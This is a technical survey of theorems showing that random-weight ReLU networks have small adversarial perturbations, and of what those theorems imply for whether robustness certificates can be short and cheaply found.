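# Adversarial examples in random-weight ReLU networks and what they imply for short robustness proofs

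## The question and the ideas it needs

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one but makes a classifier give a different answer. In the best-known cases, someone changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, and an image classifier assigns it a new label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, list further cases from speech recognition to malware detection, and note that stronger attacks later broke many of the proposed defences. That record is one reason to want proofs, since a better search might find an adversarial example where an earlier one found none. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues for AI systems that carry formal proofs of safety, likewise notes that testing can show that problems exist but not that they are absent.

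Trained networks are hard to analyse, so some theoretical work studies networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that, for one family of these networks, most inputs have an adversarial example at a distance of about $1/\sqrt d$ times the input's length, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For 10,000 coordinates, that distance is on the order of one per cent of the input's length.

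This result bears on the hope that trained networks have short robustness proofs, meaning short proofs that small changes to the input do not change the network's answer. Many researchers think that training favours simple functions. Some of the evidence comes from networks before any training. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes a general argument, and experiments consistent with it, that random weights produce functions of low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function) far more often than complicated ones. The argument implies only that any strong bias should be towards simplicity, and does not explain why networks are biased at all. If the bias is towards simplicity, the resulting functions ought to be easy to reason about, and if they are, their robustness proofs ought to be short.

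In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this on a toy problem. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on every possible input takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average. A proof that uses the broad structure of the model takes about $2^{25}$ operations and guarantees 0.953. Using more of the structure reduces the operations to about $2^{21}$, but the guarantee drops to 0.70. Understanding the models made shorter proofs possible here, but with weaker bounds, and those bounds are on average accuracy, not on robustness near one input.

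The guarantees weaken because some parts of the model look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the noise adding up in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, supported this work but came to doubt it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proving a *lack* of structure is hard, and that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Random-weight networks are an odd but useful test case for this dispute because the functions they compute are simple by some measures, even though their weights have no structure.

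### Random-weight ReLU networks

A ReLU network alternates two operations. It multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, then applies the function $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, to each coordinate. With $t$ weight matrices the whole function is

$$h(x) = W_t\,\sigma(W_{t-1}\,\sigma(\cdots \sigma(W_1 x))).$$

The number $t$ is the depth. Each coordinate to which the network applies a ReLU is a neuron. The neurons that share a matrix form a hidden layer, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. The output here is a single number, and its sign is the network's answer. The random networks defined here have no biases, which are constants that many networks add before each ReLU.

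A random-weight network is untrained, and the entries of its matrices are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. The usual variance is 1 divided by the width of the previous layer ($1/d$ for the first matrix), which keeps signals from exploding or vanishing after a layer or two. With this variance, a neuron that receives a fixed vector $v$ with $m$ coordinates computes a Gaussian sum with variance $\|v\|^2/m$, so the sum is typically about as large as the coordinates of $v$.

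The scale of the weights does not affect robustness. For any $a > 0$ we have $\sigma(az) = a\,\sigma(z)$, so multiplying a weight matrix by $a$ multiplies the output by $a$ at every input. The output keeps its sign everywhere, so the sign changes at the same points as before. The same property gives $h(\lambda x) = \lambda h(x)$ for $\lambda > 0$, so doubling the input doubles its distance to the nearest sign change. The theorems therefore measure distances as fractions of $\|x\|$.

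An adversarial perturbation is a change to $x$, small compared with $\|x\|$, that flips the sign of $h$. The adversarial distance of $x$ is the distance to the nearest point where the sign changes, measured in the Euclidean norm unless another is named. Two other common norms are $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, and $\ell_\infty$, the largest of them.

### Certificates and what they cost

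A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a given network and input, no adversarial perturbation exists within a stated radius, called the certified radius. This radius can never exceed the adversarial distance. A certificate is efficiently checkable if it can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the network. Finding one may still take longer than polynomial time, since finding a proof is often much harder than checking it.

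The spectral norms of a network's weight matrices give a robustness certificate that takes little computation. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and standard algorithms compute it quickly. ReLUs never push two points further apart, so the product $L$ of the spectral norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. To flip the sign, the output must change by at least $|h(x)|$, which requires an input change of at least $|h(x)|/L$. Every network therefore has a certificate of radius $|h(x)|/L$ at every input where $h(x) \neq 0$, but Weng and colleagues found that this radius is often close to zero for deep trained networks. The useful question is how large a radius one can certify with little computation, and how far it falls short of the adversarial distance.

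Exhaustive search is the other extreme. The activation pattern at an input is the list of which neurons are on (positive before the ReLU) and which are off. The network is linear across inputs that share a pattern, so a verifier can split the ball into patterns and check each one separately. It only needs to split on unstable neurons, which may be on at one point of the ball and off at another, but $k$ of them can still produce up to $2^k$ cases. Complete verifiers, which always reach the right answer, work along these lines and take exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes them, replace the splitting with a polynomial-time approximation and sometimes fail to certify a true claim.

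### Refuting is easier than proving

A network is not robust at $x$ if some point in the ball flips the sign of its output. One such point $y$ is enough to prove this, and anyone can check it by measuring the distance from $x$ to $y$ and running the network on $y$. Robustness is a claim about every point in the ball, so finding the right sign at a million points does not prove that the rest have it too.

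In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. The question "Does an adversarial perturbation exist within radius $r$?" is in NP. Its negation, "Is the network robust within radius $r$?", is therefore in coNP.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the "does a violation exist" form is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and at least as hard as anything else there. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or", and asks whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. Katz and colleagues give each variable an input between 0 and 1 and compute each clause as

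$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A last neuron adds up the clauses, and extra ReLUs confine the inputs to values near 0 or 1. A fast way of deciding whether the output can reach the number of clauses would be a fast way of solving 3-SAT.

Katz and colleagues offered the violating input itself as the short proof, but did not explain why its coordinates could be written in a modest number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, closed this gap by using the activation pattern instead, and also repaired a flaw in the 3-SAT construction. Given the pattern, the search for a violating input is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time and has a solution of modest length if it has any. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, applies the same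 idea to robustness in a ball and points out that it fails for the Euclidean norm, where the distance constraint is no longer linear. This seems to be a technicality, because with the pattern fixed, finding the closest violating point is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time. Hardness carries over too, because Wurm shows how to convert $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ instances into Euclidean ones.

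The robustness question is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that this "for every input" form is the one complete verifiers certify. If every true robustness claim had a short, efficiently checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the two classes differ, every efficiently checkable proof system lacks short proofs for some robust networks. This is a stronger obstacle than slow algorithms because searching longer would not help.

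### Worst-case hardness, even for simple functions

Weng and colleagues showed that even approximating the adversarial distance is hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor $(1 - o(1))\ln n$ of the true $\ell_1$ adversarial distance, where $n$ is the number of neurons. Their reduction starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. In the version with 0-or-1 inputs, each set becomes an input and each element a hidden neuron, connected so that the output is positive exactly when the sets whose inputs are 1 form a cover. The adversarial distance from the all-zero input is then the size of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate within that factor. The reduction also implies that, unless NP = coNP, some networks have no short certificate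 for any radius within that factor of the true distance.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that contains an open set, however small. A low input dimension $d$ helps, but enumerating the linear pieces takes time exponential in $d$, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this method is essentially the best possible under the standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

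The same paper contains a result that bears directly on the hope. Networks whose output is never positive give the same answer to every input when used as classifiers, and on any reasonable measure no function is simpler. Yet telling these networks apart from networks that are positive somewhere is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. So, unless NP = coNP, some networks compute a constant classifier, and are therefore robust at every radius, but have no short proof of this.

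Networks that are simple in the sense of being convex can also be hard to certify. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider sums of ReLUs with all output weights equal to 1. These functions are convex and easy to minimise, but deciding whether their Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete.

### What this leaves open

All of these theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use hand-built networks that encode a formula or a collection of sets. Sälzer and Lange show that three distinct weight values, one negative, one zero and one positive, are enough for such an encoding. Networks with independent Gaussian weights essentially never have this structure. Worst-case hardness is therefore consistent with nearly all random networks being easy to certify or nearly all being hard.

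Trained networks also vary a good deal in how hard they are to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each and found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that exact verification is fast for networks trained with a certification method in mind and much slower for normally trained ones. The difficulty evidently depends on how the weights were produced, so random weights need their own analysis.

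When no certificate turns up for a network, there are three situations to keep apart.

1. The robustness claim is false. An adversarial example lies within the radius, so there is nothing to certify and no better proof technique will help. Exhibiting the example ends the discussion.
2. The claim is true, but nobody knows a short proof. ARC compares this with the digits of π: treating them as random predicts that a tenth of them are zeros, and nobody can prove it. For a network, it would mean that every point in the ball has the right sign while all known cheap certificates stop at a much smaller radius.
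3. Somebody has proved the claim for most networks, but not for the one in hand. Theorems about random weights hold "with high probability", that is, for all but a small share of weight draws. A given network might be one of the exceptions. Sometimes a quick check rules this out, for instance when the theorem needs only a bound on the spectral norms. Other theorems rest on a condition about every large subset of a matrix's columns, and the obvious check runs through exponentially many subsets.

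The full argument behind the hope has four premises. Random-weight networks do not bear directly on the premise that training favours simplicity, but they can cast doubt on the premises that follow it.

1. Training tends to produce networks that compute simple functions, by some measure of simplicity that one can name.
2. A function that is simple by that measure keeps its sign throughout a ball of useful radius around most inputs.
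3. When a typical network computes such a function, there is a short proof, starting from that network's weights, that the sign is constant on the ball. (The word "typical" is necessary, given the constant classifiers above.)
4. One can find that proof in polynomial time, and not only check it.
5. Therefore, at most inputs, trained networks have cheap certificates of a useful radius, and one can find them cheaply.

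## Random linear classifiers and networks that narrow at every layer

The simplest random-weight network has no ReLUs and one weight matrix with a single row. It computes $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the $d$ weights in $w$ have the usual variance of $1/d$.

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ changes the output by $w \cdot \delta$. Among perturbations of a given length, the one that points along $w$ changes the output most, by $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$. Flipping the sign takes a change of $|w \cdot x|$, so the adversarial distance is exactly

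$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|}.$$

The numerator is the absolute value of a Gaussian with variance $\|x\|^2/d$. The denominator is close to 1, because $\|w\|^2$ is a sum of $d$ squares, each with mean $1/d$. The distance is therefore about $|g|\,\|x\|/\sqrt d$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian.

If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\|x\| = 100$, a typical coordinate of $x$ has size 1 and $\|x\|/\sqrt d = 1$. The median adversarial distance is then the median of $|g|$, about 0.67, which is under 1% of the input's norm. For 95% of weight draws, the distance is below 2. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the distance is also unlikely to be much smaller than $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, which makes this scale a natural benchmark for deeper networks.

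The distance is small because the weights are independent of $x$. The output is a sum of 10,000 terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. An attacker who knows $w$ can make 10,000 tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) analyze the same effect in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* for perturbations that change every coordinate by at most $\epsilon$. Such an attack moves the output by an amount proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt d$. In the example this is about $80\epsilon$, so changing each coordinate by 0.0084 flips the sign of an output of median magnitude.

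Random noise does far less damage because its effects on the output also cancel. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that a random linear classifier tolerates random noise about $\sqrt d$ times as long as its adversarial distance. With $d = 10{,}000$, that factor is 100, so the noise has to be about as large as the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds that the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$ for an attacker who can only move within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. With $m = 100$, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. Testing a network on noisy inputs can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

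### A fragile classifier with an exact certificate

The formula for the adversarial distance is also a robustness certificate, because the argument above proves that no shorter perturbation flips the sign. Computing $w \cdot x$ and $\|w\|$ takes about $2d$ multiplications. A matrix with one row $w$ has spectral norm $\|w\|$, so for a linear classifier the spectral-norm certificate $|h(x)|/L$ from the previous section equals the adversarial distance.

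So a small adversarial distance does not by itself make certification computationally hard. The example classifier has an adversarial distance of 0.67% of the norm, so the claim that it is robust out to 5% is false, and a short calculation shows this. Of the four premises behind the hope for short proofs, the random linear classifier violates the second (simple functions are robust at a useful radius) and satisfies the third and fourth (true robustness claims have short proofs, and these can be found quickly).

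### Adding hidden layers

Hidden layers might make a random classifier more or less vulnerable than a linear one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for most common architectures, the gradient of a randomly initialised network (the vector of slopes of its output with respect to the input coordinates) is large enough to give the same $\sqrt d$ scaling. Their result covers only the slope at $x$ itself. ReLUs can switch off as the input moves, and the function might flatten out before its sign changes.

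Daniely and Schacham ruled this out for networks that narrow at every layer. Write $d_1 = d$ for the input dimension and $d_2, \dots, d_t$ for the widths of the hidden layers. Their Theorem 3.1 keeps the depth $t$ constant while $d$ grows, and it has two conditions on the widths:

- Each layer is vanishingly narrow relative to the one before, so $d_{j+1}/d_j$ tends to zero.
- The last hidden layer still grows without limit. (The proof needs it to grow faster than $\ln d$, which the paper's corollary states explicitly.)

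Widths of 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 1 illustrate the shape. Under these conditions, for any non-zero input $x_0$ chosen before the weights, gradient flow of length $\tilde O(\|x_0\|/\sqrt d)$ starting at $x_0$ flips the sign of the output with high probability. The tilde hides factors logarithmic in $d$.

Gradient flow is the continuous version of gradient descent. It moves a point through input space, always in the direction that pushes the output towards the opposite sign fastest. The endpoint is no further from $x_0$ than the length of the path, so the theorem bounds the adversarial distance. Gradient descent with small enough steps closely follows the same path, so it can find the adversarial example.

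A corollary extends this to any distribution of inputs that does not depend on the weights, such as a distribution of photographs. If each fixed input resists the attack for at most 1% of weight draws, then on average over the draws, at most 1% of inputs resist. By Markov's inequality, more than 10% of inputs can resist in at most 10% of the draws.

This last condition matters because very robust inputs do exist, but picking them requires knowing the weights. For the linear classifier, the input $x = w$ has an adversarial distance equal to its whole norm. Training creates a similar dependence between weights and inputs by adjusting the weights to the data, so the theorem does not cover trained networks.

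### Why the function cannot flatten out nearby

If the input is scaled so that $\|x_0\| = \sqrt d$, the target distance $\tilde O(\|x_0\|/\sqrt d)$ is a power of $\ln d$. With the usual weight variance, $h(x_0)$ is roughly a Gaussian of constant size, so $|h(x_0)| \le \sqrt{\ln d}$ with high probability. If the gradient has norm at least some constant $a$ everywhere within distance $\sqrt{\ln d}/a$ of $x_0$, gradient flow changes the output by at least $\sqrt{\ln d}$ before leaving that ball, and the sign flips. The difficult part of the proof is the lower bound on the gradient.

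At a point $x$ with a given activation pattern, the gradient is a product of matrices,

$$\nabla h(x) = W_t^x\, W_{t-1}^x \cdots W_1^x,$$

where $W_i^x$ is $W_i$ with a zero in place of every column that belongs to a neuron that is off. About half the columns vanish at each hidden layer. As $x$ moves around the ball, different columns vanish, and the proof has to exclude the possibility that some unlucky pattern makes the product tiny.

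Daniely and Schacham do this with a property they call strong surjectivity. A matrix $W$ is $c$-surjective if its outputs on the unit ball include every vector of length up to $c$, so it can produce any output without a very large input. It is $(c_1, c_2)$-surjective if every submatrix made from at least a fraction $c_1$ of its columns is $c_2$-surjective.

Random matrices with many more columns than rows have this property. Let $W$ be such a matrix, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and fix one direction $y$ in the output space. The vector $y^\top W$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussians. Even if an adversary deletes the largest entries, the smallest $c_1 d$ entries have a sum of squares above some constant, except with probability $2^{-\Omega(d)}$. For this one direction, the bound therefore covers every choice of $c_1 d$ columns at once. A set of $2^{O(k)}$ directions comes close to every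 direction in a $k$-dimensional space. If $k$ is a small enough fraction of $d$, the total failure probability over this set is still tiny, and a convexity argument extends the result to the directions in between.

The proof works if each layer is narrower than the last by a large enough constant factor, which must be more than four. Fewer than $k$ columns cannot produce every output in $k$ dimensions, and only about half of a layer's neurons are on at $x_0$, some of them barely, so $c_1$ must be below $1/4$. The proof therefore doesn't cover a network that halves its width at each layer. Later work, starting with *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), removed the narrowing condition.

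The last step is to check that enough neurons stay on throughout the ball. The spectral norms of the matrices are bounded by a constant, so moving $x$ by $O(\sqrt{\ln d})$ moves the vector of inputs to each layer by $O(\sqrt{\ln d})$. A neuron whose input at $x_0$ is at least $c_2$ can only switch off if its input moves by at least $c_2$. The squares of these movements add up to $O(\ln d)$ across the layer, so at most $O(\ln d)$ such neurons switch off. At $x_0$, at least a fraction $2c_1$ of the neurons in every layer have inputs of at least $c_2$. Since every layer is much wider than $\ln d$, more than a fraction $c_1$ of its neurons are still on at every point of the ball.

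Each $W_i^x$ is therefore $c_2$-surjective, and the product of $t$ such matrices is $c_2^t$-surjective. Because the product has only one row, this means that its norm is at least $c_2^t$. The gradient thus has norm at least $c_2^t$ everywhere within distance $c_2^{-t}\sqrt{\ln d}$ of $x_0$, as the proof requires.

The factor $c_2^{-t}$ is constant only because the depth is fixed, and a NeurIPS reviewer of Daniely and Schacham objected that it grows exponentially with depth. If $c_2$ were $1/2$, then at depth 8 and $d = 10{,}000$ the guaranteed path length would be about $256 \times 3 = 768$, which is useless for an input of norm 100. The theorem shows how the distance scales as $d$ grows, but it is not a numerical prediction for a network of realistic size.

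### The MNIST experiment

The same reviewer asked whether the lemmas hold at realistic sizes. The published paper has a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Daniely and Schacham scaled the images to norm $\sqrt{784} = 28$, which makes $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ equal to 1. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in every hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones. They then ran gradient descent from 1,000 examples and, for most of them, found an adversarial example within a few units.

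This experiment is weak evidence for the theorem. The networks are trained, so their weights are not independent Gaussian draws, and their hidden layers all have the same width. The experiment also uses only one value of $d$, so it cannot show how the distance scales with $d$. "A few units" is noticeably more than the 0.67 for a random linear classifier, and is perhaps a tenth of the image's norm. Still, these trained networks were fragile at distances not wildly different from the linear benchmark.

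### Fragility that comes from the data

Another group of theorems gives a similar distance with conditions on the data but none on the classifier. Their main tool is the isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a region covers at least half of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point of the sphere is close to that region.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to a classifier that divides the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions into classes. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and draw a random point from that class. With probability at least

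$$1 - V_c \sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

the classifier either gets the point wrong or changes its answer within distance $\epsilon$, measured along the sphere. The number $V_c$ is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform spread over the sphere. For $n = 10{,}000$ and a class spread evenly over half of the sphere, $V_c = 2$, and at $\epsilon = 0.03$ the probability is at least 98.6%. No classifier can escape this, however anyone builds it.

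The weak point is $V_c$, since the bound in this example becomes vacuous once $V_c$ passes about 143. Real image classes are far more clustered than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues show the effect of clustering with "big MNIST", in which they replace each pixel by a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. The dimension grows by a factor of $b^2$, but they prove that the best achievable robustness grows by a factor of $b$, as does the norm of the images, so the higher dimension does not make this task any harder to do robustly.

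A random linear classifier on the same images behaves differently. Its adversarial distance is about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Both $\|x\|$ and $\sqrt d$ grow by a factor of $b$, so the distance stays the same and the classifier becomes $b$ times more fragile relative to the norm, entirely because of its weights.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the sphere with a smooth generative model, a function that turns a $d$-dimensional Gaussian vector into an image. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no class contains more than half of the images, then over 80% of images are within distance $2L$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. If the data are scaled so that a typical image has norm about $\sqrt d$, this distance is small relative to the image's norm when $L$ is much less than $\sqrt d$.

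Fawzi and colleagues also compared the bound with real networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the bound implies that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation of at most 10% of the norm. The corresponding perturbation size was about 0.02% of the norm for two standard trained networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound may be loose, as they acknowledge, but the gap of several hundredfold for the standard networks suggests that much of their vulnerability comes from the data. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration directly from datasets and likewise concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

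*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality to the randomness of the weights rather than the data. Rotating a Gaussian weight matrix does not change its distribution, so a fixed input to a random network behaves like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. If both output signs occur on a fair share of the rotated inputs, most of those inputs are near a sign change. This argument is shorter than the one through surjectivity and covers convolutional networks, but it does not provide a way to find the adversarial example.

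### Changing a few coordinates by a lot

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019), which inspired Daniely and Schacham, measures perturbations by the number of coordinates they change. It argues that in a ReLU network with $m$ classes, changing about $m+1$ coordinates is usually enough to reach any chosen class.

Shamir and colleagues' method draws a path in the space of outputs from the current answer to the target, then follows it by adjusting only the chosen coordinates. Wherever the network is linear, one can adjust $m$ coordinates to move $m$ outputs along the path by solving for the required step. At a boundary where a ReLU switches, the required direction can reverse and trap the search, but one extra coordinate provides a way around. The number of changed coordinates stays the same however many steps the search takes. On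 MNIST, which has ten classes, they found 11 pixels whose values they could alter to turn a "7" into any other digit. They did not prove that the search always reaches its target.

However, the changes can be huge. Daniely and Schacham give the example of a linear classifier with weights of magnitude at most $1/\sqrt d$, an output of at least 1, and input coordinates between $-1$ and 1. For $d = 10{,}000$, changing one coordinate by $s$ moves the output by at most $s/100$. To bring the output to zero, eleven coordinates must change by at least 100 in total, so at least one changes by 9 or more, far outside the permitted range. The perturbation's Euclidean length is at least 30, whereas the typical adversarial distance for a random linear classifier of this size is 0.67. Shamir and colleagues note that their argument fails for Euclidean distance, where many small steps can add up to a long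 one, and leave that case open.

### Consequences for certificates

The theorems about data apply equally to every classifier, including linear ones with exact one-line certificates, so we cannot use them to determine which networks have short proofs. They can also fail to apply when the data are clustered. Daniely and Schacham argue that the interesting tasks are those for which some robust classifier exists, because people recognise images without being fooled by tiny changes. On such a task it still makes sense to ask whether a particular network is robust and whether its weights yield a proof. Their theorem implies that, for most inputs to a random network that narrows at every layer, no certificate can have a radius above $\tilde O(\|x\|/\sqrt d)$, however long the proof.

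De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound on the adversarial distance. When the hidden layers are infinitely wide, the distance is at least of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability over the draw of the weights. This does not certify any given network, but for narrowing networks the spectral norms provide a certificate of about the right size.

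In the network with widths 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 1, the matrices have spectral norms of about 1.3, 1.3 and 1, so $L$ is about 1.7. Each ReLU layer halves the average square of the signal, so the median output, again with $\|x\| = 100$, is about 0.34. The certified radius $|h(x)|/L$ is therefore about 0.2. The two ReLU layers also shrink the gradient to a norm of about 0.5. A move of length 0.67 switches only a few per cent of the neurons, so the gradient stays roughly constant and the adversarial distance is about $0.34/0.5 \approx 0.67$, the same as for the linear classifier.

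The certificate thus falls short by a factor of about 3.5. If the layers narrow more sharply, the spectral norms approach 1 and the factor approaches $2^{(t-1)/2}$, which is 2 at depth 3 and about 11 at depth 8. This factor does not grow with the input dimension. For these networks, claims of robustness beyond a radius of about 0.67 are false, and claims up to 0.2 have a certificate that takes little compute to find and check. Only the claims in between are true but not provable by this method.

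## Deep random networks with layers of widely varying width

Daniely and Schacham's proof requires every layer to be narrower than the one before it, but many real networks widen somewhere. The proofs that cover these networks show that they are almost linear near the input, so the attack on a linear classifier still works.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) did this first for a single hidden layer, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network is

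$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $k$ is the width, the entries of each $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, and each $a_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. They scale the input so that $\|x\| = \sqrt d$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, one step along the gradient, of length at most $C\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$, flips the sign of the output. The constant $C$ does not depend on $d$ or $k$, so the perturbation is again about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. The width can be anything from roughly $(\log d)^6$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$, so the hidden layer may be much narrower or much wider than the input.

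A single step works only if the slope at $x$ is still accurate at the end of the step. To see why it is, take $d = 10{,}000$ and a step of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the weights. The step turns the input through an angle of 0.01 radians. A neuron with random weights switches on or off with probability equal to this angle divided by $\pi$, so about 0.32% of the neurons switch. Their contributions to the gradient point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so their sum has length about $\sqrt{0.0032} \approx 0.056$, or 8% of the gradient's norm of about 0.71.

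This agrees with the 2015 conjecture by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. They found that one gradient step is often enough to fool trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as confirming the conjecture for random weights.

The attack also works without the gradient at $x$. Since $\sigma(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$, the network is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values. Moving along the vector $v = \sum_i a_i w_i$ changes the linear part at a rate of $1/2$ per unit of length and has almost no effect on the rest, where the signs cancel. An attacker can therefore use the same line for most inputs, choosing only whether to move forwards or backwards along it, but the step must be about $\sqrt 2$ times as long as one along the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues point out that this makes $v$ a "universal" perturbation. *Adversarial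 Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves the related result that, for two-layer random networks, a linear classifier can recover the labels of inputs from their one-step adversarial perturbations alone.

Bubeck and colleagues also ran experiments on deeper networks, which their theorem does not cover. They drew random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width and input dimension $d$ from 10 to 500. For each setting, they tried 100 networks with 100 inputs each and looked for the smallest multiple of the gradient that flips the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, they succeeded on every sample once both $d$ and the width exceeded 50. The success rate also reached 100% for deeper networks, but the $d$ and width required appeared to grow with the number of layers.

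The success rates alone are weak evidence that the perturbations were small, because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient and an input with 500 coordinates has a norm of only about 22. The step lengths are better evidence. The average multiple of the gradient and the average gradient norm both stayed roughly constant as $d$ rose from 10 to 500, while the input norm grew sevenfold.

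### The theorem for deep networks

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved the deep version in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Let the network have $\ell$ hidden layers (so its depth is $t = \ell + 1$) with widths $d_1, \dots, d_\ell$, and give the weights their usual variances. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest of the numbers $d, d_1, \dots, d_\ell$. Their Theorem 1.1 provides constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ that depend only on $\ell$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, suppose that

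$$d_{\min} \ge c_1 (\log d_{\max})^{c_2} \log(1/\delta).$$

Then for any fixed input $x \ne 0$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, there is a single gradient step $\eta\nabla h(x)$ that reaches an output of the opposite sign and at least the same magnitude, with

$$\frac{\|\eta\nabla h(x)\|}{\|x\|} \le c_3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

It suffices to take $c_2 = C_2\ell$, $c_1 = (C_1\ell)^{c_2}$ and $c_3 = C_3^{\ell}$, where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are absolute constants.

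The width condition limits only the gap between the narrowest and the widest layer. Widths can rise and fall in any order, as long as all are large and each is at most polynomial in the others. For example, an input of 10,000 coordinates followed by hidden layers of 100, 50,000 and 1,000 neurons has acceptable relative widths, though the widths themselves are too small. The bound on the perturbation contains the input dimension $d$ and not the width of the narrowest layer, so including a layer of only 100 neurons does not make the network robust.

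Both constants get worse as the depth $\ell$ increases. The permitted perturbation grows exponentially with $\ell$, and the required width grows even faster because the logarithm is raised to a power that depends on $\ell$.

### The proof

As before, we scale the input so that $\|x\| = \sqrt d$. The proof first shows that the output at $x$ is not too large and the gradient there is not too small. It then shows that the gradient hardly changes in a ball around $x$.

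**The output and the gradient at $x$.** Which neurons are off at $x$ depends on the same weights that make up the gradient, but a symmetry removes this dependence. If we reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron in the first hidden layer, the new weights are exactly as likely as the old ones. The neuron switches between on and off at $x$, but the amount it contributes to the gradient when it is on stays the same. Applying this idea layer by layer, Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient at $x$ has the same distribution as if each neuron's state were set by a separate fair coin flip, independent of the weights.

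With high probability, at least a third of the coins in every layer then come up "on", and each layer shrinks the gradient by at most a factor of two. This gives

$$\|\nabla h(x)\| \ge \frac{1}{2^{\ell+1}} \quad\text{and}\quad |h(x)| \le c\,2^{\ell}\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

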